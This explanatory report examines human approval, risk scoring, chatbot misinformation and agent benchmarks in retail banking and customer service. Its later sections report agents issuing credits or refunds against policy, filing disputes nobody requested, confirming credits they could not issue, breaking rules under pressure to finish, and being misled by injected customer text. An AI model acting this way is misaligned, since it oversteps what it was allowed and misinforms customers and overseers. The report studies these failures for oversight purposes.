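| Refuse a loan | 3% | 70% | £600 | £12.60 | £10 | Yes |
| Refuse a loan, with a weaker reviewer | 3% | 20% | £600 | £3.60 | £10 | No |

Having staff review the refund would cost £3 and prevent only 70p of harm, even if the reviewer caught every mistake. If the harm equals the amount refunded and the other figures stay the same, approval is worth its cost only for refunds above about £214. The bank therefore has a reason to let the assistant make small refunds alone and send large ones to staff for approval.

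The card block is the most error-prone action in the table, but it is also where approval makes least sense. Three blocks in ten are mistaken, each costing the customer only about £15 of inconvenience. The other seven stop a real thief. If a thief spends £100 on average while the block waits for approval, the delay costs an average of £70 per case, plus £3 for the review. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reach a similar view without estimating costs. They recommend human approval where risk is higher, but note that it can slow urgent decisions. They give fraud detection as an example of where supervision by exception is suitable.

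Payments to new payees are the opposite. The agent gets only one in 200 wrong, but approval would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught just 15% of the errors. Approval would stop being worthwhile for payments below roughly £1,600, assuming the bank recovers the same proportion.

The loan refusal is the close call, because requiring a reviewer's approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about 56% of wrong refusals.

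### What the cost model leaves out

Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. Suppose the loan reviewer reverses 1% of correct refusals, and each of the resulting loans loses the bank £500 on average. That adds £4.85 to the cost of each review (97% × 1% × £500), raising it from £10 to £14.85. The review then costs more than the £12.60 of harm it prevents.

The model also uses averages, so it doesn't distinguish scattered errors from one fault repeated across thousands of customers. At an error rate of 0.5%, a bank that makes 1,000 new-payee payments a day should expect about five wrong ones daily. The average would be the same if the agent made no mistakes for 199 days and then, after a faulty update, got all 1,000 wrong on the next. At £5,615 each, that day's errors would cost £5.6 million. Approval might be worth much more than the formula suggests, because a clerk who spots the pattern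 can stop all the payments. It might also be worth much less, because a clerk who is fooled by the first wrong payment may approve the rest. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one fault could affect several firms at once.

Some errors go undetected. A customer who receives £8,000 too little will complain, but an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may assume the refusal was fair. If the bank discovers only half of its wrong refusals, the true error rate is 6% and approval prevents £25.20 of harm per case, not £12.60. A bank that estimates *p* from complaints therefore tends to review too little in the decisions where customers are least able to recognise an error.

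Finally, whoever pays for the review may not suffer most of the harm. Suppose that £540 of the £600 falls on the applicant, who borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, and £60 on the bank, which loses a profitable customer. The review then saves the bank only £1.26 per refusal and costs it £10. A bank that considered only its own losses would drop the review, even though the bank and the applicant together would be better off keeping it.

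### Scores that combine impact and autonomy

Few organisations know their error rates well enough to use such a formula. Many rate each factor on a short scale instead and combine the ratings into a score.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which include autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. They average the ratings, but a single 3 makes the agent high-risk, as does L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. An agent counts as low-risk only if every rating is 1. Apart from the adjustment for autonomy level, an agent's tier therefore matches its highest rating. The average never changes the tier, because it can reach the threshold of 1.5 only if at least one rating is 2 or more, which already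 rules out the low tier.

This approach is cautious but coarse. A fully autonomous read-only agent is high-risk because of its autonomy, and an assistant that drafts wire transfers would be high-risk because a wire is irreversible, but the framework can't be used to tell which is worse. The ratings also leave plenty of room for judgement. Liu and colleagues' worked example puts decision-support systems in the high tier, because some of them handle regulated data, and agents that execute transactions in the medium tier. It gives the transaction agents a 1 for authority to act, although the framework's criteria reserve a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. With a 3, those agents would be high-risk too. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring among the framework's main limitations.

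Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula designed for financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is impact, from 1 to 10, and *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the total number of points for the agent's tools. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. *T* is capped at 20 so that a harmless agent cannot reach a high tier just by having many tools. The maximum score is 38. Agents that score below 15.2 are in the lowest tier, and those that score 28.5 or above are in the highest.

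An agent with one tool for wire transfers and four for reading internal data has a *T* of 7. If its impact is set to the maximum of 10, it scores 32.8 with full autonomy, which puts it in the highest tier. If a person must approve every transfer (*A* = 1), it scores 8.8 and falls in the lowest tier. No set of tools could move it to a higher tier, because the score cannot exceed 14 at *A* = 1. Even at *A* = 2, where transfers go out automatically unless somebody objects in time, the agent scores 14.8 and stays in the lowest tier.

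Approval thus lowers the formula's risk score a great deal, whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The formula may even count approval twice, since Narayanan and Nagaraj define an impact of 10 partly by the absence of human confirmation, so adding a reviewer could lower *I* as well as *A*. The formula also contradicts Hsu and colleagues' claim in some cases. One agent in the paper's simulation only reads documents, through 60 tools, and scores 9.2 when a human approves every action. With full autonomy it would score 14, well above the 8.8 of the wire-transfer agent with one-click approval.

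Any score that multiplies ratings has a more basic problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that an ordinal scale only ranks things. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no definite meaning. Suppose one agent has an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 2, and another has an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 5. Their products are 18 and 20, so the more autonomous agent looks riskier. If the bank relabelled the impact of 9 as 20, keeping all the impacts in the same order, the products would be 40 and 20 and the ranking would reverse.

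Such reversals can also occur in risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into a level of risk. Krisper repeats an example in which one fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix rates the weekly leak as the higher risk, although the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A bank could make the same mistake by treating one lost £8,000 payment a week as a higher risk than 500 wrong £35 refunds, which would cost £17,500.

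Cox (2008) shows in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The invented figures for card blocks and new payees fit that pattern, and customer banking may well fit it too.

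Taking the highest rating, as ARC does, avoids multiplication but still assumes that a 3 for data sensitivity is as serious as a 3 for reversibility. Krisper would replace ratings with estimates of real quantities, each given as a range to reflect uncertainty. Some harms, such as the distress of a wrongly refused applicant, are hard to price, but even wide ranges can settle some questions. On the figures above, if the error rate for new payees is between 0.1% and 1%, approval prevents £3.93 to £39.31 of harm per payment and costs £4, so it is worthwhile across almost the whole range. If the error rate for loan refusals is between 1% and 5%, approval prevents £4.20 to £21 of harm and costs £10, so the bank would need better data to decide.

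## What can go wrong when the AI only gives information?

When a bank's AI assistant answers a customer directly, the customer is the only person who could catch a mistake, and they usually asked because they didn't know the answer. An analyst who asks an AI system for a draft, by contrast, can correct it before publishing it. The risk to customers is easy to overlook because systems that only answer questions sit at or near the bottom of most scales of autonomy, and looking up a fact leaves nothing to reverse.

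### How a false answer causes a loss

Suppose the customer with the £35 overdraft fee asks whether the bank will charge it again. The assistant says the bank charges it at most once a month, but the terms allow one charge a week. The customer leaves the account overdrawn for three more weeks and pays another £105. The assistant moved no money, and the loss followed from the customer's own decision, which was reasonable given the answer.

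The bank may never find out, because all three fees are correct under its terms and the conversation looks like thousands of others. The customer may not connect the fees with the answer, or may assume they misunderstood it. A payment to the wrong account is easier to catch because the bank has a record of it and somebody notices that the money is missing.

Even a rare error can affect many people. If a large bank's assistant answered 10 million customers a year and misled one in 1,000, it would mislead 10,000 customers a year.

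Correcting false information does not always undo its effects. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that debt advisers have met people who had first received incorrect information from general-purpose AI services, and had to steer them back to a safer course. Mills links this to the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps shaping decisions after it is corrected.

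### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline does not accept such claims after travel.

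Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the reduction afterwards. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

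Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, and that terms in its tariff, the contract governing its fares, protected it.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline first argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible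 for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada either, because the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at such short notice. Air Canada's tariff argument failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

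Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges, and awarded damages of C$650.88. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because Rivers used a total of C$1,630.36 for the two fares, which add up to C$1,640.36.

The damages were worth a little under £400 at the time. That is close to £420, the amount at which answering a question becomes as risky as preparing an £8,000 payment, based on the invented figures used earlier.

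The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the Canadian law firm Lerners points out. An airline that submitted its contract terms might have done better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. It is also unclear what kind of chatbot gave the answer, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal. An outdated scripted chatbot could have given the same answer, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

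The case does show how a company can learn of such an error. Air Canada admitted the mistake almost three months after the conversation, to a customer who had saved a screenshot and kept asking. Other passengers may have read the same answer and given up when the airline refused them.

### The invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them asked customer support why. An AI system replied under the name "Sam" and, according to eWeek, wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such policy.

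The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others took it for an official change. Several said they were cancelling their subscriptions, dev.ua reports. A company representative replied three hours later that the policy did not exist, and co-founder Michael Truell later apologised. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, presents the episode as a warning to companies that want to replace support staff with automation.

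The answer was convincing because it explained a real fault. The user had been logged out, and customers have no easy way to check a policy that the company might not have published yet. Anysphere was lucky that the post, although it spread the falsehood, also let the company see and correct it within hours. If a bank's assistant invented a rule about fees in a private chat, the bank might not find out.

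### How often are AI answers about money wrong?

In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools with 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving suitable warnings. In 2026 Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools.

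| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the 2026 test each answer received up to 20 marks for accuracy, so Gemini's 67% means that its answers averaged about 13 marks, not that a third of them were wrong. An answer could lose marks for one outdated figure in an otherwise sound explanation. The lower scores in 2026 don't show that the tools got worse, because the questions were different. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. The rankings partly support this, since Perplexity came first in one test and joint last in the other. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with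 search switched on.

In 2025 Which? asked AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. In 2026 Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist, Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three tools failed to find the best ones. The tools did best on debt repayment tips, equity release and the value of the state pension, where accurate answers were easy to find online. A bank should therefore worry most about figures that change and questions that contain a mistake.

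An academic paper, *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), reports similar errors in a fairly small language model trained for personal finance and tested on 504 questions from Reddit. The model occasionally gave plausible but false details, such as outdated tax brackets or grant programmes that did not exist. Other language models ranked its answers against those of rival systems, so the study gives no error rate either. However, it found that answers could be relevant to the question even when the facts or the reasoning were wrong, and that the model's answers were consistently well organised and sympathetic in tone. A customer who judges an answer by how well it reads would miss such errors.

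In the survey that accompanied the 2025 test, Which? found that 51% of British adults used AI to search for information, and nearly half of those trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. About one person in six relied on AI for financial advice.

All of this concerns general-purpose tools, most of which search the open web. A bank's assistant has an easier job when it explains the bank's own fees, but there is much less evidence about how well banks' assistants do this. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025) reports a study in which 190 mystery shoppers tried the webchats of ten British financial firms and found marked differences between those run by AI and those run by people. However, the shoppers assessed their own experience, and a customer may be satisfied with a confident answer that is false.

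### Where information becomes advice

British rules classify answers largely by how closely they fit the individual. Mills describes regulated financial advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, which a firm needs FCA authorisation to give. Guidance provides information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. Since 6 April 2026, a category between the two, called targeted support, has covered pensions and investments. The table shows how each might apply to a customer who has £30,000 in a savings account and asks what to do with it.

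| Kind of answer | What the firm does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States facts | You can pay up to £20,000 a year into ISAs |
| Guidance | Explains or narrows the options | Cash suits money you may need soon, and investments suit money you can leave for at least five years |
| Targeted support | Makes a suggestion designed for a group of similar customers | People with large cash savings and no early need for them could consider this fund |
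| Regulated advice | Recommends something for this person | Given your income, your debts and your plan to retire at 60, put £15,000 into this fund |

The FCA created targeted support because it estimates that the market for advice and guidance serves around 23 million people poorly. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) lets firms with the new permission make suggestions to groups of consumers who share certain characteristics. The firm defines the groups and writes the suggestions in advance. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, the firm judges whether a suggestion is suitable for the group without assessing each customer, but it must not make the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the suggestion may not suit a particular customer. It might know this from something the customer has volunteered.

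This condition is awkward for a chatbot because a chat invites people to explain themselves, whereas an online form collects only the facts the firm asks for. If the customer with £30,000 mentions an expensive credit card debt halfway through the conversation, a suggestion to invest may no longer be suitable, and the firm could hardly claim it had no way of knowing. The assistant has to detect the remark, recognise why it matters and withhold the suggestion.

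General-purpose chatbots can give much more personal answers without these obligations. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) disputes the FCA's position that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice. Mills noted that regulated firms complain that they cannot offer similar help, and recommended reviewing the question within three to six months (Skadden, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). In October 2026 the FCA called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots. They may therefore expect help or compensation that is not available.

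### Why a personalised answer carries more risk

A personalised answer can be wrong in more ways than a general one. Suppose a customer asks their bank's assistant how much more they can pay into ISAs this year. They have paid in £8,000 at this bank and £5,000 at another. The assistant has a record of only the first amount, so it subtracts £8,000 from £20,000 and answers £12,000, when the right answer is £7,000. The general answer, that the limit is £20,000 across all of a person's ISAs, would have been correct.

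A personal answer can go wrong in more ways than a general one. If an assistant states the rule correctly 98% of the time, has the customer's facts right 97% of the time and applies the rule correctly 95% of the time, and these errors are independent, then 2% of its general answers and nearly 10% of its personal answers are wrong. The bank can also check a general answer once and use it for everyone, but it cannot check a personal answer before the customer asks. And customers are probably more likely to act on an answer that mentions their own balance.

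General answers can also mislead. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without naming a country, three of the five tools gave information that was irrelevant in Britain. Nobody can say how much a person could borrow for a mortgage without knowing what they earn. Refusing to personalise can also leave people without help, which tests of accuracy don't measure. Only about 9% of British consumers receive regulated financial advice, and many of the others may get no help at all. Mills suggests that the FCA might later let firms use AI in a more personalised way if the risk of error falls.

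### What companies do about false answers

The usual technical measure is retrieval-augmented generation, which ties answers to approved documents. Software searches the company's terms and policies for passages that match the question and gives them to the language model, with an instruction to answer only from them. This helps with questions the model could not otherwise answer, such as what the terms of a particular bank's overdraft are, but the search may find the wrong passage, the document may be out of date, or the model may misread it.

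*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence of misreading. It tested models on questions from a professional exam for investment analysts. Even with retrieval, the models made errors of knowledge, reasoning and calculation. GPT-4o, by now an old model, reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer in about 30% of its mistakes at the easiest level. Citing a source also doesn't guarantee that the answer follows it. In the 2025 test by Which?, Copilot listed Which? as a source for a travel question but ignored its advice.

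A company can avoid having the model write rates and fees itself. The assistant identifies the customer's account, looks up the fee in the bank's price list and inserts it into a sentence that staff have approved. This should prevent outdated or invented figures if somebody maintains the list, but the assistant can still choose the sentence for the wrong account. Approved wording also may not help the customer much. FCA's *Money talks* describes a pilot in which the FCA compared a chatbot that gave AI-generated answers to a fixed set of questions about cash savings with an ordinary web page of questions and answers. Adding the chatbot did not help people choose the right account, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025).

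An assistant can also refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. A bank might have it explain what an ISA is, refuse to say which fund to buy, and pass customers to staff if they mention debt problems or a bereavement. Both measures depend on the assistant recognising the case, which is hardest when it is confidently wrong. Speaking to a person may not correct the error either. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the chatbot's answer, but the call was about the price, and Moffatt had no reason to ask again about a rule that seemed settled.

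Complaints reveal few of these errors, so a bank has to look for them by checking a random sample of conversations against its own terms. If one answer in 1,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 answers has only a 63% chance of containing at least one false answer, and the bank would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. It could find serious errors with less work by sampling more heavily from topics where a wrong answer would cost the customer most, such as tax limits, deadlines and refund conditions.

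## How reliably do AI agents carry out customer requests?

When an AI agent refunds a fee, moves a flight or replaces a card, it changes a company's records, so researchers can test its work. They build a simulated company, have an agent handle a customer's request, and check whether the records are correct afterwards. In these tests, agents have improved greatly since 2024 at shop returns and flight changes, but the best published score for banking requests is only about 50%. Companies' own figures cover real customers, but they usually measure how much work the AI took over, not how often it was right.

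### How τ-bench tests a service agent

The standard test is τ-bench ("tau-bench"). Sierra, an American company that sells customer service agents, released it in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing the database. The shop has 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

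A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent must return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

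When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the only correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the required facts. The agent passes only if both are right. This check is fast and objective, but it covers only the result. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

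The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply others, such as the airline's baggage allowances. To test how much agents relied on the written policy, Yao and colleagues removed it. The score of GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline, whose rules are less intuitive. An agent can apparently do ordinary shop work largely by common sense, but common sense would help much less with a bank's rules on disputed payments.

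### Succeeding every time

A language model may handle the same request differently each time, so one success does not show that an agent is reliable. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k ("pass hat k") as the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If researchers run a task *n* times and *c* attempts succeed, they estimate its pass^k as

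C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For a task that succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success at every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. But tasks are rarely equally hard. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has the same 90% average, and its pass^8 is also 90%.

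An agent's pass^8 is its chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts. Comparing the measured pass^8 with the figure expected if every task were equally hard helps to show whether the agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or scattered across them. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at shop tasks in 2024, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if every task were equally hard. Its measured pass^8 was just under 25%, so some tasks were much harder for it than others. A bank can send the types of request that often fail to staff, but if failures are scattered, it doesn't know in advance which customers need help.

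For a customer who asks once, the relevant measure is pass^1, the chance that the assistant succeeds on a single attempt. Pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task, matters more to the bank, which may see an assistant handle a request correctly a few times and then let it handle the same request from thousands of customers.

How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on its autonomy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, although the reliability gains on τ-bench were moderate.

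### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table compares the best score in the first published results for each of three versions of the test with a recent high score. The recent retail score comes from AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, which collects published results. The recent airline score comes from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which reruns the test mainly to compare providers of the same models. The first banking score comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), and the recent one from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

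| Version | First published best score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, August 2026) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, November 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

The gains are large, but the measurements are inexact because the test makers have changed some tasks and different groups run the tests with different software around the model. Some of the original tasks were also faulty. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. In some of the tasks it leaves out, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy said it must not cancel, so an agent could fail by following the policy. The best agent scored 83% on the 26 tasks that were kept.

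The banking version is harder because the agent has to find the rules before it can apply them. Shi and colleagues wrote 698 documents for an imitation bank, covering its products, fees and internal procedures. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine to ten tool calls, and the agent can discover some of the tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but given the card's recent transactions, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. In another, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent fails if it files the dispute first.

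Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the right documents was only part of the problem. The three best models in Artificial Analysis' results have since beaten that score, with between 50% and 52%, even though they had to search for the documents themselves. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports a lower score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and says the best pass^4 in its comparison rose from 9.3% to 20.6%.

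The researchers chose tasks hard enough to tell models apart, whereas many bank customers ask for something simple, such as replacing a damaged card. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of a real bank's requests that an agent could handle.

### Unfinished requests and broken rules

A score of 80% doesn't show what happened in the other 20% of cases. Giving up on a £35 refund and paying one against the rules each count as one failure, though the first leaves the customer to ask again and the second loses the bank £35.

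In an early breakdown of 36 failures by GPT-4o in the shop, Yao and colleagues found that the agent used a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information in 55% of cases. It misunderstood the rules and took the wrong kind of action in 25%, and completed only part of a multi-part request in just 19%.

A more recent and larger study, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), separates rule-breaking from other failures. It tested 16 systems for Salesforce, which sells customer service software. Of the 555 tasks, 165 explicitly prohibited something, such as using a particular tool or changing a particular record. The systems made 2,640 attempts at these tasks.

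| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 66.8% |
| Broke no tested prohibition but failed in another way | 24.4% |
| Broke at least one tested prohibition | 8.8% |

Obeying the prohibitions was therefore much easier than doing the job. The middle group includes wrong actions that no prohibition covered, as well as unfinished work, so it is not harmless. An agent may also obey a prohibition only because it did nothing. On the other hand, the last group includes forbidden actions that the agent tried but the software blocked.

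Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas. The average score there was 56%, about 21 percentage points below the next hardest area, and the best system scored 68%.

Suppose, using invented costs, that every request in the middle group is an unfinished £35 refund that costs the bank £6 in staff time, and every breach in the last group is a £35 refund the bank should not have paid. In 1,000 requests, the bank would lose £1,464 on 244 unfinished refunds and £3,080 on 88 wrong ones, so the breaches would cost about twice as much even though there are far fewer of them. If each wrong refund were instead a £500 credit for a disputed payment, the breaches would cost £44,000.

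Leaving a task unfinished can also be the more expensive error, for example when an agent fails to block a stolen card. A bank should therefore set separate targets for the two kinds of error for each type of action. Hsu and colleagues go further and would not certify an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however good its average performance.

### Breaches hidden by a good result

Checking only the final records also misses some breaches. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked conversations that τ-bench had counted as successes for violations such as breaking the policy, describing it inaccurately, reporting the wrong data or going against the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of these conversations contained at least one violation, depending on the model and on whether it was working for the shop or the airline.

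The range is alarming, but the violations varied in seriousness. For example, an agent may give the right refund but misstate the rule behind it, which harms the customer only if they later rely on what it said. GPT-5 identified the violations, although it was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark as well as in the agents.

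Rabanser and colleagues looked at a narrower set of breaches: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common across all models. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models had the fewest violations. The top agent in Princeton's airline table committed one of these breaches in about 2% of cases, but the test had only 26 tasks, which is too few to estimate the rate of a rare event well.

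Agents sometimes break a rule because they believe the customer. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the bank's system shows that a disputed payment is still under review. The customer then says the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents issue the credit without checking. Agents can also do too much, as in Sierra's description of agents that correctly order a replacement card and then file a fraud dispute without asking.

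A false confirmation causes a different kind of harm, because the customer stops chasing a refund that isn't coming. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the user asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. The agent fails if it confirms the credit anyway. In another task, the company's instructions tell the agent never to say that the company has denied a refund, but to say that the request is with the finance department. Nobody has sent the request there, so an agent that follows the instructions misleads the customer.

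Agents under pressure to finish may also break rules rather than leave a request unfinished. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks they cannot complete without breaking a rule. Fourteen of these concern unauthorised transactions, such as paying an insurance claim on hold for a fraud review. The software tells the agent to finish and prompts it again whenever it stops. The paper argues that tests without such pressure may underestimate how often agents break rules when they work alone. If a bank instructs its assistant to resolve as many requests as possible, or rewards it for doing so, the assistant may therefore leave fewer refunds unfinished but make more wrong ones.

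### Text from outsiders

Service agents read text that the company did not write, such as customers' messages, attached documents and web pages. Some of it may mislead the agent because it is wrong or contains a prompt injection. In a mild example from one of the refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer claims in a comment that an employee has already agreed to a full refund.

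A chatbot misled by a false claim may give a wrong answer, but an agent that can make payments may send money before anyone notices. Mao and colleagues describe how a problem in the language model can spread to payments and then lead to breaches of financial rules. Spending caps and similar controls can limit the damage even when the agent is misled.

Good scores on most of the tests above are little evidence that an agent is safe from deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, studied only ordinary variation and accidental faults.

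### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

The simulated customers in these tests usually stick to their instructions. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer service expertise read 194 conversations from the banking version, and only four contained a mistake by the simulated customer that could have caused a competent agent to fail.

Even when simulated customers follow their instructions, they can behave differently from real ones. A real customer may forget which card they lost, or ask about a fee halfway through a dispute. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers do not capture differences in expertise, colloquial language or ambiguous wording. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

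Speech makes the work harder still. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks in simulated phone calls with accents, background noise, interruptions and poor connections. Text agents that reason before they answer completed about 85%, but they had an easier job. When the sound was clear and nobody interrupted, the voice agents completed 31% to 51%. The most common obstacle was checking the caller's identity, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or an email address may never find the account. Sierra published these results in the spring of 2026, so newer voice agents may do better.

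### Results with real customers

The most famous figures are self-reported by Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, that the time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat enquiries is the best sign that the assistant solved customers' problems, since a chat can also be short because the customer gave up. Klarna gave no figure for wrong refunds or other breaches of policy.

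In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a human, but it kept the assistant. The episode suggests that a company can automate most of its chats and still have too few staff for the rest.

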